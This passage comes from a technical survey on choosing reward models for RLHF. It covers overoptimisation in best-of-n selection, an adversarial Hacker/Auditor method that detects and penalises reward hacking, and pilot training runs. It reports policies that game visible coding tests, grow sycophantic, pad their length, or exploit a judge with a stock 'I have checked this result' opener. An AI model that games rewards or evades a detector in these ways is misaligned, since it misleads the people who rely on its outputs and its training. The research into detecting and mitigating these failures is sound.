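Gui and colleagues looked for such errors in the responses that Frick and colleagues had collected from four models on five tasks. For 13 reward models, they compared the average correctness of the four highest-scored responses out of 32 with the average of all 32. The highest-scored responses were worse than average in only six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in coding. With InternLM2-7B as the judge, the highest-scored of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

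Ordinary ranking accuracy would have revealed most of these failures. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to predict where limiting the number of samples would help on the other half. Their measure of the highest-scored responses had an AUC of 0.983, and ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. The difference was not statistically significant. Average accuracy may therefore be enough for best-of-32 selection, but this result doesn't show that it is enough for a long training run, which can move the policy much further.

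*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes a similar point about experiments with a gold reward. Comparing only average scores, as is usual, misses differences among high-reward responses, which have a larger effect on training. The paper therefore compares the full distributions of the gold and proxy rewards.

### A policy trained to find errors

Sampling from the starting policy won't find errors that depend on several steps of learning. A policy trained to exploit the judge can find them, as Adv-RM showed. Beigi, Jin and colleagues train a second network to detect the exploits as the policy finds them (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, 2026).

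They call the policy the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker is rewarded for a high score from the reward model and for convincing the Auditor, with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible:

$$r(x,y)+\lambda\log A(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the Auditor's probability, and λ is the weight on avoiding detection. The logarithm approaches zero when the Auditor assigns a low probability to an exploit and becomes strongly negative when it assigns a high one.

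The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues therefore compare the internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses in the original data. They treat a Hacker response as a likely exploit if it scores above the preferred response but its representation differs from the rejected response's in a different direction than the preferred response's does.

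After this contest, they train an ordinary policy with PPO and multiply its reward by $A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ controls how much reward suspected exploits lose. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to Kim and colleagues' measure. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming is how often it exploits visible tests instead of solving the coding problem. The last column is the share of problems on which its code passes hidden tests.

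| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy and gaming that training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. It also did better than retraining the judge on the Hacker's responses. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. A developer may therefore be able to keep an exploitable judge and add a detector, instead of choosing a different judge.

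To choose between judges, a developer could train a Hacker against each one and have people or an answer key check its high-scoring responses. The share of bad responses would estimate how exploitable the judge is. The developer would have to use the same search for every judge, because the search's design changes the result. In one comparison, 71% of the Hacker's suspected exploits were real when it used the objective above, but only 44% were real when it used the ordinary policy's adjusted reward.

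This kind of search requires a lot of compute and access to the reward model's internals. The experiments used eight GPUs for about 72 hours. A Hacker may also find errors that ordinary training would never reach, which would make a judge look worse than it is. The search can also miss real errors. Beigi and colleagues warn that their method may not be enough for failures caused by flaws in the preference data. For example, if people had preferred confident wrong answers, the Auditor might treat such answers as genuine. But the method still worked in a test where the exploits' internal representations pointed in the direction of preferred responses, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.82 normally. It also helped with length, reducing the average response from 341 tokens to 157.

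Testing in one domain can also miss weaknesses in another. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length was only slightly better than chance at detecting gaming in code, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55. The Hacker's gaming transferred between domains more easily than the Auditor's detection did. Training the Hacker to exploit coding tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for agreeing with users.

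### A short training run

The most direct estimate comes from a pilot run. The developer briefly trains a policy on each judge, checks samples of its responses against a gold reward, and counts the bad responses that the judge accepts. The pilot needs several random seeds because the criterion concerns the worst policy that training could produce. It should use the same starting policy, training method and KL penalty as the full run.

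Pilot runs can end before the policy finds an exploit. Huang and colleagues' policy began exploiting its fine-tuned verifier only after about 450 iterations, so a pilot of 300 iterations would have missed the failure. The timing also depends on the kind of exploit. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the reward and true performance diverged early and abruptly in coding but only after much of the training in the sycophancy experiment, so a pilot long enough to find gaming in code could miss sycophancy.

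Suppose a bad habit appears in one response in 100,000 and its odds double every 50 steps. At step 300 it appears in 0.06% of responses, so a check of 1,000 responses would probably miss it. It appears in 14% by step 700 and 91% by step 1,000. A developer is more likely to catch the habit early by checking the responses whose scores have risen most than by checking a random sample.

A pilot with a smaller policy would take less compute, but that policy might never sample the errors that a larger one finds. A pilot also needs a gold reward that does not share the judge's weaknesses.

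### A choice between two judges

An invented example shows how the criterion can change a developer's choice of judge. The starting policy writes 10,000 answers, half of them correct. Judge A accepts every answer that opens with "I have checked this result," and 200 wrong answers and 200 correct ones do. Judge B also accepts 200 wrong answers, because it misses unrelated arithmetic slips, and it rejects more correct answers than A does when they take unfamiliar forms. The policy can learn to open with the sentence A accepts, but it can't reliably produce the slips that B misses.

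The last two rows of the table use a limit of 1 nat, which lets the policy put the opening sentence on up to 52% of its answers, half of which are still wrong. Judge B's false positives stay at 4% of the wrong answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 200 of 5,000 | 200 of 5,000 |
| Correct answers rejected | 200 of 5,000 | 600 of 5,000 |
| Average accuracy | 96% | 92% |
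| Worst-case accuracy over all distributions | 48% | 36% |
| Reachable worst-case accuracy | 74% | 98% |

Judge A scores higher on both average accuracy and unrestricted worst-case accuracy. Judge B scores higher on reachable worst-case accuracy, because its additional errors are rejections that the policy gains nothing by reproducing. The overall false-positive rate is 4% for both judges, so it does not show this difference, which comes only from the type of error.

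Judge A is the better choice for light selection, and judge B for training long enough for the policy to learn the sentence. Suppose the policy answers each problem correctly half the time, and the developer uses best-of-4 selection with no training, breaking ties at random. The selected answer is correct about 90% of the time with judge A and 88% with judge B.

### Whether a pessimistic choice teaches too little

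A judge that rejects every response has a reachable worst-case accuracy of 100% but gives the policy no training signal. The criterion can therefore favour judges that are merely strict. For example, training with Huang and colleagues' strict rules produced a worse policy than training with the same rules combined with a fallible language model.

Too much caution had a similar effect in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. Moderate settings of $\gamma$ both reduced hacking and improved useful performance, because good responses kept about 80% of their reward while exploits kept only 5% to 7%. Higher settings reduced hacking further but also suppressed good responses. Giving the Hacker a stronger incentive to avoid detection lowered the final policy's sycophancy from 36.4% to 34.9%, but also lowered its helpfulness from 78.6 to 73.9.

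To avoid favoring a judge merely for being strict, a developer can use reachable worst-case accuracy only to exclude clearly exploitable judges. The best remaining judge is the one whose policy improves most on the gold reward in its worst pilot run. A judge that rejects everything would produce no improvement, and neither would one that scores everything the policy writes nearly equally, which is the problem Razin and colleagues describe.

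Developers can also limit how much they optimize instead of choosing a more cautious judge. Gui and colleagues kept every reward model but limited the number of samples wherever the highest-scored responses in one half of the data were worse than average. On the other half, this raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with this problem. The gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points, because there was no sign of the problem for most reward models and they were still used with the full 32 samples.
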